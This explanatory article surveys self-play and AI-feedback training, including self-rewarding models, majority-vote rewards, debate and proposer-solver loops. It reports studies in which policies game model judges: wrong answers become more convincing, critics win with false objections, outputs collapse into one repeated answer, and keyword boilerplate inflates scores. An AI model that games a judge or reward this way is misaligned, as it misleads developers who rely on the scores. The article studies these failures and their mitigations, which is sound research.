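# Echo chambers and reward gaming in self-play training where models critique each other

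## How do models train on each other's critiques?

Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict a vast quantity of existing text, and then they adjust it by scoring the answers it writes. People used to supply most of those scores, either directly or through a second model fitted to their preferences. Increasingly, the scores come from another language model or a copy of the model being trained. Self-play is training in which copies of one model, or two models trained together, act as each other's opponents, set each other's tasks or grade each other's answers. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself in this way. The rules of Go determine who won, but when language models train one another, a third model often chooses the winner.

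### Learning from a score

The adjusting stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, answers the same question several times. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and the model's weights are then updated to make higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used variant that measures each reward relative to its group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers eight times, and six answers earn 1 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.75, so each rewarded answer gets an adjusted reward of +0.58 and each unrewarded one gets −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, nothing changes. A simpler related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected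 answers.

Training pushes the model toward answers that get a higher reward, however that reward was produced. Sometimes a program can set the reward by comparing the answer with an answer key or running the code the model wrote. Such a check is ground truth, meaning it doesn't depend on any model's opinion, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the reward is a model's verdict, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model or person whose verdict becomes the reward is called the judge.

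### Why the judge is usually a model

Training on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of labels, which are expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to do without most of them by writing 16 short principles about harmful behaviour and having models apply them. In the first stage, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer against a principle and rewrote it. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful, and the team trained a model to imitate them. In the second stage, a model picked the less harmful answer in each of 182,831 pairs. A preference model trained on those picks, together with human labels for helpfulness, then supplied the reward. This was the origin of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

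Speed was another motive, because the developers can change what the model is trained to do by editing a principle and generating the labels again, without a new round of human work.

Some tasks have no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. People may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one on such tasks. The team at Google DeepMind expects that developers could use the previous generation of a model to judge the next, which would make the judge weaker than the model it grades.

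Developers can connect the policy and its judge in several ways, and one example question is enough to compare them. A shop raises the price of a $100 jacket by 20 per cent, then later cuts the new price by 20 per cent. What does the jacket cost now? The right answer is $96, because the cut applies to $120, but it is easy to answer $100 by mistake. Today's models usually answer this correctly, but here it stands in for questions at the edge of what a model can do.

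### A model grades its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to both write answers and grade them. The model writes four answers to each prompt, then scores each answer out of five against a written rubric. It repeats the scoring three times and averages the results. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), and the updated model writes and grades the next batch.

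Suppose two of the four answers reach $96 and two reach $100. If a neatly explained $100 answer scores highest and a garbled $96 answer scores lowest, training on that pair makes the model more likely to answer $100.

The judge and the policy are the same model, so the judge changes as the policy trains. Yuan and colleagues chose this design because they reasoned that a frozen judge limits how far the policy can improve. Training starts from human-written material (3,200 example answers and 1,630 graded ones), but no ground truth enters afterwards. They found that the model improved at following instructions but not at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggested to them that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

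Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a simpler version on school mathematics, in which the model accepts or rejects its own answers. The model acts as a reference-free judge, meaning it sees no answer key. Zhou also ran an exact-match check on every final answer, hidden from both the judge and the training, to see whether the answers the judge accepted were correct.

### A model earns reward for agreeing with itself

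Counting a model's answers can replace the judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics question 32 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Answers that matched it got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. If 19 of the 32 answers to the jacket question give the wrong total of $100, those 19 get the reward even though the other 13 are correct.

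The rationale for the method is that a majority is more reliable than a single answer when the model is right more often than not. If a model reaches the correct answer, $96, in 60 per cent of its attempts and $100 in the others, the majority will be $96 roughly five times in six. If it reaches $96 only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will usually be wrong. Each step takes a fresh vote from the current model, so the target changes with the policy, and the training never uses ground truth.

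### A proposer and a critic argue before a judge

Debate is the oldest of these proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses cases where a person may be unable to check an answer directly but able to follow a dispute about it. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements before a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and self-play is supposed to make both agents strong. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments can show where the claim holds. They intended the judges to be human, but because human time is expensive, they also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

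Kenton and colleagues use a language model as the judge from the start, and give the two sides different jobs:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution and writes a critique, under a word limit of between 50 and 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge, a smaller model, reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
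4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

Suppose the proposer answers $100 because equal percentages cancel. The critic points out that 20 per cent of $120 is $24, and only two of the eight votes go to the proposer, so the proposer earns a reward of 0.25 and the critic earns 0.75. Training then makes the answer $100 less likely and this kind of objection more likely. Now suppose the proposer answers $96. The critic still earns more for every vote against the answer, so a false objection that moves three votes earns 0.375, the same reward as a true objection that moves three. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions, but that prompt doesn't change the reward formula.

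One policy plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. Ground truth serves only to measure the outcome, as in Zhou's set-up. Removing the critic leaves plain RLAIF, which is close to what the debate literature calls consultancy, where one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Replacing the judge with an answer checker then gives RLVR. Kenton and colleagues ran both variants for comparison.

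People often confuse debate training with a second use of the word "debate", in which several models discuss a user's question when it is asked, read one another's drafts and settle on a reply. That discussion doesn't change the models' weights, so a mistake in it spoils only one reply. Debate training uses the argument to produce a reward, so a mistake by the judge alters how the policy answers every later question. Irving and colleagues note that the finished system can give its answer without a debate.

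### One role writes problems and another solves them

All the loops so far need a supply of questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model invent them. In one kind of task, the task writer produces a short program and an input. For the jacket, the program would multiply a price by 1.2 and then by 0.8, and the input would be 100. The Python interpreter runs the program, which filters out broken tasks and gives the correct output, 96. The solver, which is the same model under another prompt, earns a reward of 1 if it predicts that output.

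The task writer's reward depends on how hard the problem is for the solver. The reward is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore gives the writer a reward of 0.75. Training in both roles updates the same model. The interpreter, which provides the ground truth, stays fixed.

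Even an interpreter checks only what the task exposes. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) gives an example from a similar loop. If the solver has to write code and its program calls the same rounding function as the reference program, the solver passes whatever it believes about how that function rounds, so the check doesn't detect a false belief.

Outside programming, there may be no interpreter to check answers. R-Zero keeps the self-play game but treats the majority vote of the solver's own answers as correct, so *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classes it as "ungrounded" self-play. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge and trains it as well. The task writer gets a higher reward when the judge scores the solver's answers low, and the solver gets a higher reward when the judge scores them high. The judge learns from pairs of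 answers whose ranking the designers fix in advance. For instance, the solver's answer ranks above the task writer's own attempt at the same problem, because training has rewarded only the solver for answering well. This ranking is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, and all three participants change during training with no outside check on any of them.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and these mistakes have different consequences. In a hypothetical example, two judges each assess 100 answers to mathematics questions, 60 right and 40 wrong, and make the same number of mistakes.

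| | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts | Both accept, if their mistakes are independent | Both accept, if their mistakes coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 54 | 54 | about 49 | 54 |
| 40 wrong answers | 16 | 16 | about 6 | 16 |

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that a judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40 per cent. Each judge accepts 70 of the 100 answers although only 60 are right, and this difference of 10 percentage points is the judge–truth gap. The gap is the number of wrong answers accepted (16) minus the number of right answers rejected (6), as a percentage of all answers, so a judge that made 16 mistakes of each kind would have no gap despite being a poor judge.

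The last two columns concern how correlated the judges' errors are. A developer might reward an answer only if both judges accept it. This rule cuts the number of accepted wrong answers from 16 to about 6 if the judges' mistakes are independent, but leaves all 16 if their mistakes coincide. Real pairs fall between these cases, and a correlation coefficient measures where, from 0 for independence to 1 for complete overlap. If 10 wrong answers got past both judges, the coefficient would be about 0.38, the top of the range that Zhou measured between judges from three different model families.

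Mistakes can also be correlated across questions. A training update combines the effects of many questions, so mistakes that push it in unrelated directions largely cancel out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that the update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30 per cent of correct labels at random, but not when they flipped the same share by a common rule. A judge that makes frequent, random mistakes may therefore do less damage than one that rarely errs but always does so in the same way.

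### Shared error and empty victories

The false-positive rate in the table describes the 40 wrong answers that the policy happened to write. Training moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepted, so its next 40 wrong answers may all resemble the 16 that passed. The judge would then accept 94 of 100 answers, although only 60 of the 100 would be right, as before. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task better.

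The effect predates model judges of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. It then optimised against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one that scores highest. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

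Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since linked the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data the imitation learned from. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in that data and *K* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Past *K* ≈ log *M*, further movement brings no further gain and risks hacking. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only about 2.3.

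Bai and colleagues saw a mild case of reward gaming. When they trained their model too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Such phrases win approval without helping the user. In debate, a critic can similarly win by talking the judge out of a correct answer.

The other failure is shared error, which can occur before any training. If the policy, critic and judge all assume that equal percentage increases and decreases cancel out, the wrong answer of $100 passes without objection, and the developers see only agreement. The danger seems greatest when copies of one model fill every role, though models from different developers can share mistakes too. An early essay, *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, warned that training a model on its own outputs could strengthen its existing faults, and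 noted that the older literature on self-training had long recognised the problem.

Echo chambers and reward gaming can reinforce each other. If the policy and its judge share a mistake, the wrong answer is reliably rewarded, so reinforcement learning will make it more frequent. Conversely, if the judge is a copy of the policy or learns from the loop's output, a wrong argument that wins changes which answers the models later treat as correct. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject the correct answer, $96, a few hundred times. The policy stops writing $96 and its answers converge on $100. If the developers then replaced the judge with a majority vote, the vote would unanimously confirm $100.

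## Why does a model that grades its own answers become more convincing but not more correct?

A model that grades its own answers can raise its score by getting more questions right or by writing wrong answers that pass more often. Only a check from outside the loop can distinguish the two. In Zhou's experiment, the hidden exact-match check showed that almost all of the increase in the score came from wrong answers.

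### Zhou's experiment

Zhou trained Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The main results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions. Each answer holds a final number and a short trace of the working.
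2. The same model, under a prompt that calls it a "strict educational grader", scores each answer between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. Where a question has both an accepted and a rejected answer, one of each becomes a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Each run had two rounds. Zhou ran the exact-match check on 1,319 questions outside the training set.

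The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was 73.5 ± 1.1 percentage points across three runs with different random seeds. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought the model got nearly everything right, although about four in five of its answers were wrong.

### Where the extra approvals came from

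The gap depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *n* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance = *a* × (1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

and subtracting the accuracy leaves

gap = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *n*.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer (*f* = 1 and *n* = 0), and it then equals 1 − *a*. It can therefore reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20 per cent of the time, but at most 5 points for one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

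Before training, the judge in one of Zhou's runs accepted 96.4 per cent of right answers and 65.1 per cent of wrong ones, which gives an overall acceptance rate of about 0.71. By the end, it accepted 96.5 per cent of right answers and 90.6 per cent of wrong ones. With accuracy at 0.20, overall acceptance was then 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.92, which is about 0.72 higher than accuracy. The acceptance rate for right answers barely changed, so the increase came from accepting more wrong ones.

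The judge also became nearly useless as a filter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge by its "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. Based on Zhou's figures, 27 per cent of accepted answers were right before training, a gain of about 7 points. After training, 21 per cent were right, a gain of about 1 point.

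Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Because the policy and the judge are the same model, Zhou checked whether the judge had just become more lenient by freezing the original judge and showing it the wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 test questions. The frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 65 to 89 per cent for the 4-billion-weight model, from 44 to 93 per cent for the 8-billion one and from 60 to 89 per cent for the 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding doesn't explain the increase. They were cleanly laid out, with the mistake in the arithmetic.

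The way the loop builds its training pairs helps to explain this. At the start, about 73 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, and so are about 97 per cent of rejected ones. If verdicts on the four answers to a question were independent, roughly seven in ten pairs would contain two wrong answers. Such a pair can't teach the policy which number is right, only which kind of wrong answer passes.

Zhou also ran a control that kept the data and training method but replaced the judge's verdict with the exact-match check. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1. With the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, which shows that the inflation came from the judge's verdict. But even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only 3 points in such a short run, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence that a model can never learn from its own verdicts.

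### Does the judge favour its own work?

The judge may pass these answers because it wrote them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used the term self-preference for a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text that people consider equally good. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries, and each model disproportionately chose its own. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, self-preference rose linearly with recognition. They took this as evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but said the correlation didn't prove it.

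Summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own summary may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. When strong models preferred their own answers, they were mostly right. On mathematics questions where only one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97 per cent of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 per cent of the time.

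In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) set out to correct a flaw in that second figure. A question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, and on a hard question it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it. Across reruns of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average. In the rerun of the summarisation test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own inferior summaries *less* than other models' inferior summaries. Even with the control, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself an advantage of about 20 points on mathematics and on general knowledge, although the mathematics figure rests on only 20 questions. Chen and colleagues had reported that long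 reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias, but under the stricter control it reduced the bias in some models and increased it in others.

Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average and between 0.32 and 2.94 depending on the model. Revealing the names weakened the effect slightly, which suggests that the models respond more to a familiar style than to authorship. The comparison controls for answer quality because it uses different models' rankings of the same answer, but it doesn't show that the other seven models were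 right, and the doctors' review of the answers is still incomplete.

The size of the effect also varies between model families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written marking criteria, and found that a small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points while Llama models showed no strong bias.

 
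The same 2026 study found comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

However, self-preference can't explain Zhou's result. Every answer came from the judge's own model from the start, so authorship doesn't explain why later ones passed more often. If anything, the frozen judge was more lenient toward the retrained model than toward its own unmodified copy. Self-preference may instead raise the pass rate at which a loop starts. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own family. Verifier gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family.

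### Judges from other families accept the same mistakes

That finding suggests an easy remedy, using a judge from another developer. Zhou gave the 4-billion-weight policy's answers to several judges that were not used in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
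| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only against its own verdicts, yet its mistakes also became more convincing to models from Meta and Google. The panel in the last row is the strictest way to use three judges, but it still accepted 55 per cent of wrong answers in this run and 65 per cent on average over three runs. On 255 questions, all three judges accepted the policy's wrong answer only after training, and on 117 of those, none of them had accepted the earlier answer. Training had therefore produced new errors that all three judges missed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar transfer outside mathematics, where policies trained against a small judge learned outputs that also convinced stronger judges.

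When Zhou used the three-judge panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 per cent, but accuracy didn't change. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85 per cent of wrong answers, up from 56 per cent. Training the Qwen policy against the Llama judge alone left a gap of about 40 points.

Zhou gives a mathematical reason why adding votes doesn't help. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, and the panel's rule never counts an extra approval against an answer, then the panel is also more likely to accept a more plausible answer. If the judges vote independently at a given level of plausibility, the panel's chance of accepting is at least the product of the judges' individual chances. For example, three judges who each accept a very plausible answer 97 per cent of the time will unanimously accept it 91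 per cent of the time. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same scale of plausibility, and that the policy can produce wrong answers near the top of that scale. Only experiments can show whether real models meet those conditions, and Zhou's Qwen runs come close.

### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on grade-school problems to 20 per cent, which is very poor for a model of this kind. The policy had its reasoning mode switched off and had to return a bare final answer and a short trace. Qwen3-4B solves about 93 per cent of these problems when it can reason first. When Zhou let the policy reason, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The headline result therefore describes a model at the limit of its ability, a condition Zhou simulated by restricting a model on easy questions.

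Zhou estimates which loops are at risk by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, *f* × (1 − *a*), both measured before training. This risk score is the first term of the gap formula. It correctly predicts a weaker effect for Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers, but it does less well among the four sizes of Qwen3. The figures below come from the 128-question subset, which was slightly easier than the full test.

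| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers accepted before | Risk score | Gap after training | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18% | 67% | 0.55 | 64 points | 84 points |
| 4 billion | 31% | 65% | 0.45 | 61 points | 70 points |
| 8 billion | 32% | 44% | 0.30 | 62 points | 67 points |
| 14 billion | 42% | 61% | 0.35 | 53 points | 61 points |

The 8-billion-weight model has the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. Its judge was the strictest at the start, but training raised that judge's false-positive rate the most. A low score may mean only that the policy hasn't yet learned to produce what the judge will accept. The ceiling, 1 − *a*, is a safer guide because it holds however the judge changes.

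Many judges start out lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, an exception cited in the same review, accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39 per cent of right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, 60 to 65 per cent of the mistakes made by the best three were wrong answers they accepted, although that share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

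A loop with plenty of room for error doesn't always go wrong. Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate climbed from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate rose. Only the seed differed, so whether training exploits the judge's weak spot seems to be partly luck. The hacked Gemma runs also produced longer outputs, whereas the wrong answers that Qwen got accepted had become shorter, so a filter on length would not catch both.

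### Scores can rise without any training

On harder tasks, accuracy is low even when the model can reason fully. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, then used the same model as the judge to pick the best one (best-of-N). Hidden tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's score exceeded the actual pass rate by 20 points. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate of the chosen programs rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. No weights changed, so selecting the programs the judge rates highest is enough to inflate the score.

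The gap depended heavily on the judge's instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B judged a set of programs under a strict prompt, it rejected so many that the gap was −11 points. Under a more lenient prompt, the gap for the same programs was +72 points.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar inflation in conversation. The researchers had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge, revising college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose, but scores from human raters using the same criteria levelled off and then fell. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation also faded when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, so their shared history seems to have been important. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and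 human ratings of its later drafts improved.

A case from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in working systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that automatically rewrote another model's instructions to raise its score from a judge model. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the rewritten instructions made every explanation open with boilerplate full of those keywords. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the pass rate on explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while precision in identifying defects did not change. This is one incident, not a controlled trial, but it shows the same pattern when a reusable prompt is optimized instead of a model's weights.

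### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject when unsure, but this did little, and the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of the trained policy's wrong answers (its false-positive rate). Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the policy's answer, to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent. The same change cut a Llama judge's rate to 3.5 per cent.

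The jacket question shows why the order matters. A judge that first reads "up 20 per cent, down 20 per cent, so the price is back to $100" only has to find a fluent argument acceptable, while one that has already written $96 has to notice that the numbers differ. Zhou calls the influence of the shown answer anchoring. The strictest version hides the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem. On the full test set, that version accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of right ones.

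A judge that solves the problem without using the policy's answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. The judge solved 93 per cent of these questions, so if it were working independently, its false-positive rate should not exceed about 7 per cent. Under the "be careful" prompt the rate was 71.9 per cent, about ten times that limit, which shows that the judge was still relying on the answer it saw.

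Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented inflation, but accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. The result was similar with the Gemma policy, where the judge accepted about 0.5 per cent of wrong answers. However, the judges in that comparison differed in more than whether they solved the problem first. The judge that did so was a Qwen model with reasoning switched on and a budget of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary Gemma judge had 256.

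The method needs a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first reduced the 8-billion-weight judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, and a 14-billion-weight judge did no better. The 1.7-billion-weight judge's own programs were mostly wrong, and its gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit tasks like summarizing a report, where two good answers will differ. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research, suggesting that a judge might commit to marking criteria or tests before it reads the answer.

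Finally, the judge's mistakes must differ from the policy's. They mostly differed in the mathematics experiment, because the judge could solve 93 per cent of the questions and the handicapped policy could solve about 20 per cent. A policy that already answers as well as it can would share more mistakes with a judge built from the same model. If that judge also reasons that equal percentages cancel, it will write down $100 as its own answer and then accept the policy's answer of $100.

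## What happens when agreement is the reward?

A judge that solves the problem first and then compares answers is checking whether the policy agrees with it. Majority voting removes the judge and rewards the policy for agreeing with its own most common answer. A persuasive explanation doesn't increase the reward, because only the final answer counts. But if the policy makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training rewards that mistake as the correct answer.

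### How a vote becomes a reward

Suppose the policy answers the jacket question 16 times. Nine attempts end in $100 and seven reach the correct $96. Under a majority-vote reward, each $100 answer earns 1 and each $96 answer earns 0. A self-consistency reward can also equal the share of attempts that give the same answer, in which case each $100 answer earns 9/16 (0.56) and each $96 answer earns 7/16 (0.44).

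The graded version produces the same update when the group contains only two different answers, even though it looks gentler. After the usual adjustment for the group's mean and standard deviation, both sets of rewards become +0.88 for each $100 answer and −1.13 for each $96 answer. Training makes $100 more likely, so the next vote might split 11 to 5, and a later one 14 to 2. Once all 16 attempts end in $100, every answer earns the maximum reward of 1. Because the rewards are all equal, the question provides no further training signal. The rule would penalise any stray $96 that appeared later.

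*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) calculates the average push for a simple case of two possible answers and three attempts. If the policy gives one answer with probability *p*, the push towards that answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The push is zero at an even split and at unanimity, and strongest when *p* is about 0.79. When *p* is 9/16, the push is about a third of its maximum, so a narrow lead grows faster as it widens, then slows to a stop near unanimity.

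*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking more attempts quickly removes the error from an unlucky draw, but makes a wrong majority more certain. If the policy answers $100 in 55 per cent of its attempts, a majority vote picks $100 about 65 per cent of the time with 15 attempts and about 84 per cent of the time with 101.

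*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found across several benchmarks that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Votes are also more spread out on hard problems, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation then magnifies the error. If four of 16 attempts share a wrong answer and the other 12 all differ, each of the four gets an adjusted reward of +1.73, about twice the +0.88 in the jacket example.

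### Large early gains, then collapse

Voting still works well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from outside them. With each collection, peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. With two of the three, the peak matched what the same training achieved with ground truth.

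The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with ground truth, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the ground-truth run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward under the voting rule, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Training on the easier MATH collection for more than two passes led to a similar decline.

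The reward can't be used to detect this collapse, because it is highest afterwards. Shafayat and colleagues therefore set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, with their true answers, and used accuracy on those problems to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gain. A set that small can reveal a collapse, though it would probably miss a decline of a point or two. Early stopping also only preserves the gains from voting, and the ground-truth run on DAPO eventually reached higher accuracy.

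They also tried computing the votes once from the starting model and keeping them fixed, and training on only the easiest third of the problems. Both made training more stable, with accuracy close to that of the best runs. The results were weaker in a later paper, *RESTRAIN*, in which Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests. Plain voting reached 42.2 per cent, fixed votes 43.1 and easy problems 42.8, while training on ground truth reached 51.4.

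The early gains also depend on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested voting on small Qwen and Llama models in mathematics and science. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, held up under prolonged training; every other pairing of model and subject failed. Rewarding a model for its own certainty instead of for agreement failed even with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

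In one example, after 846 training steps on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It earned full reward because all its attempts gave 0. The model could still do the calculation but had learned not to report the result.

Rahman and colleagues traced the difference between models to whether their written reasoning supported their answers. They got a Llama model to learn from votes by first training it on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning that ended in the right answer. Training on the final solutions alone didn't work. This method also relied on ground truth, but used it before the voting began.

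### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Wilson and colleagues look at whole batches of problems to explain how accuracy could double even if a vote only returns what the model already tends to say. Each update changes weights that all problems share, and in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on it. A wrong vote on the jacket question therefore has little effect on the model's answer to it, and much depends on the other votes in the batch.

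Random label errors weaken the expected update without changing its direction. Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30 per cent of labels leaves 40 per cent of its strength. Real votes also largely preserved the direction: across five models, the update from votes pointed the same way as the update from ground truth, after correcting for sampling noise. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of those problems.

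The same thing happened on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on votes. Of 68 on which the majority was correct, only three had a wrong majority afterward.

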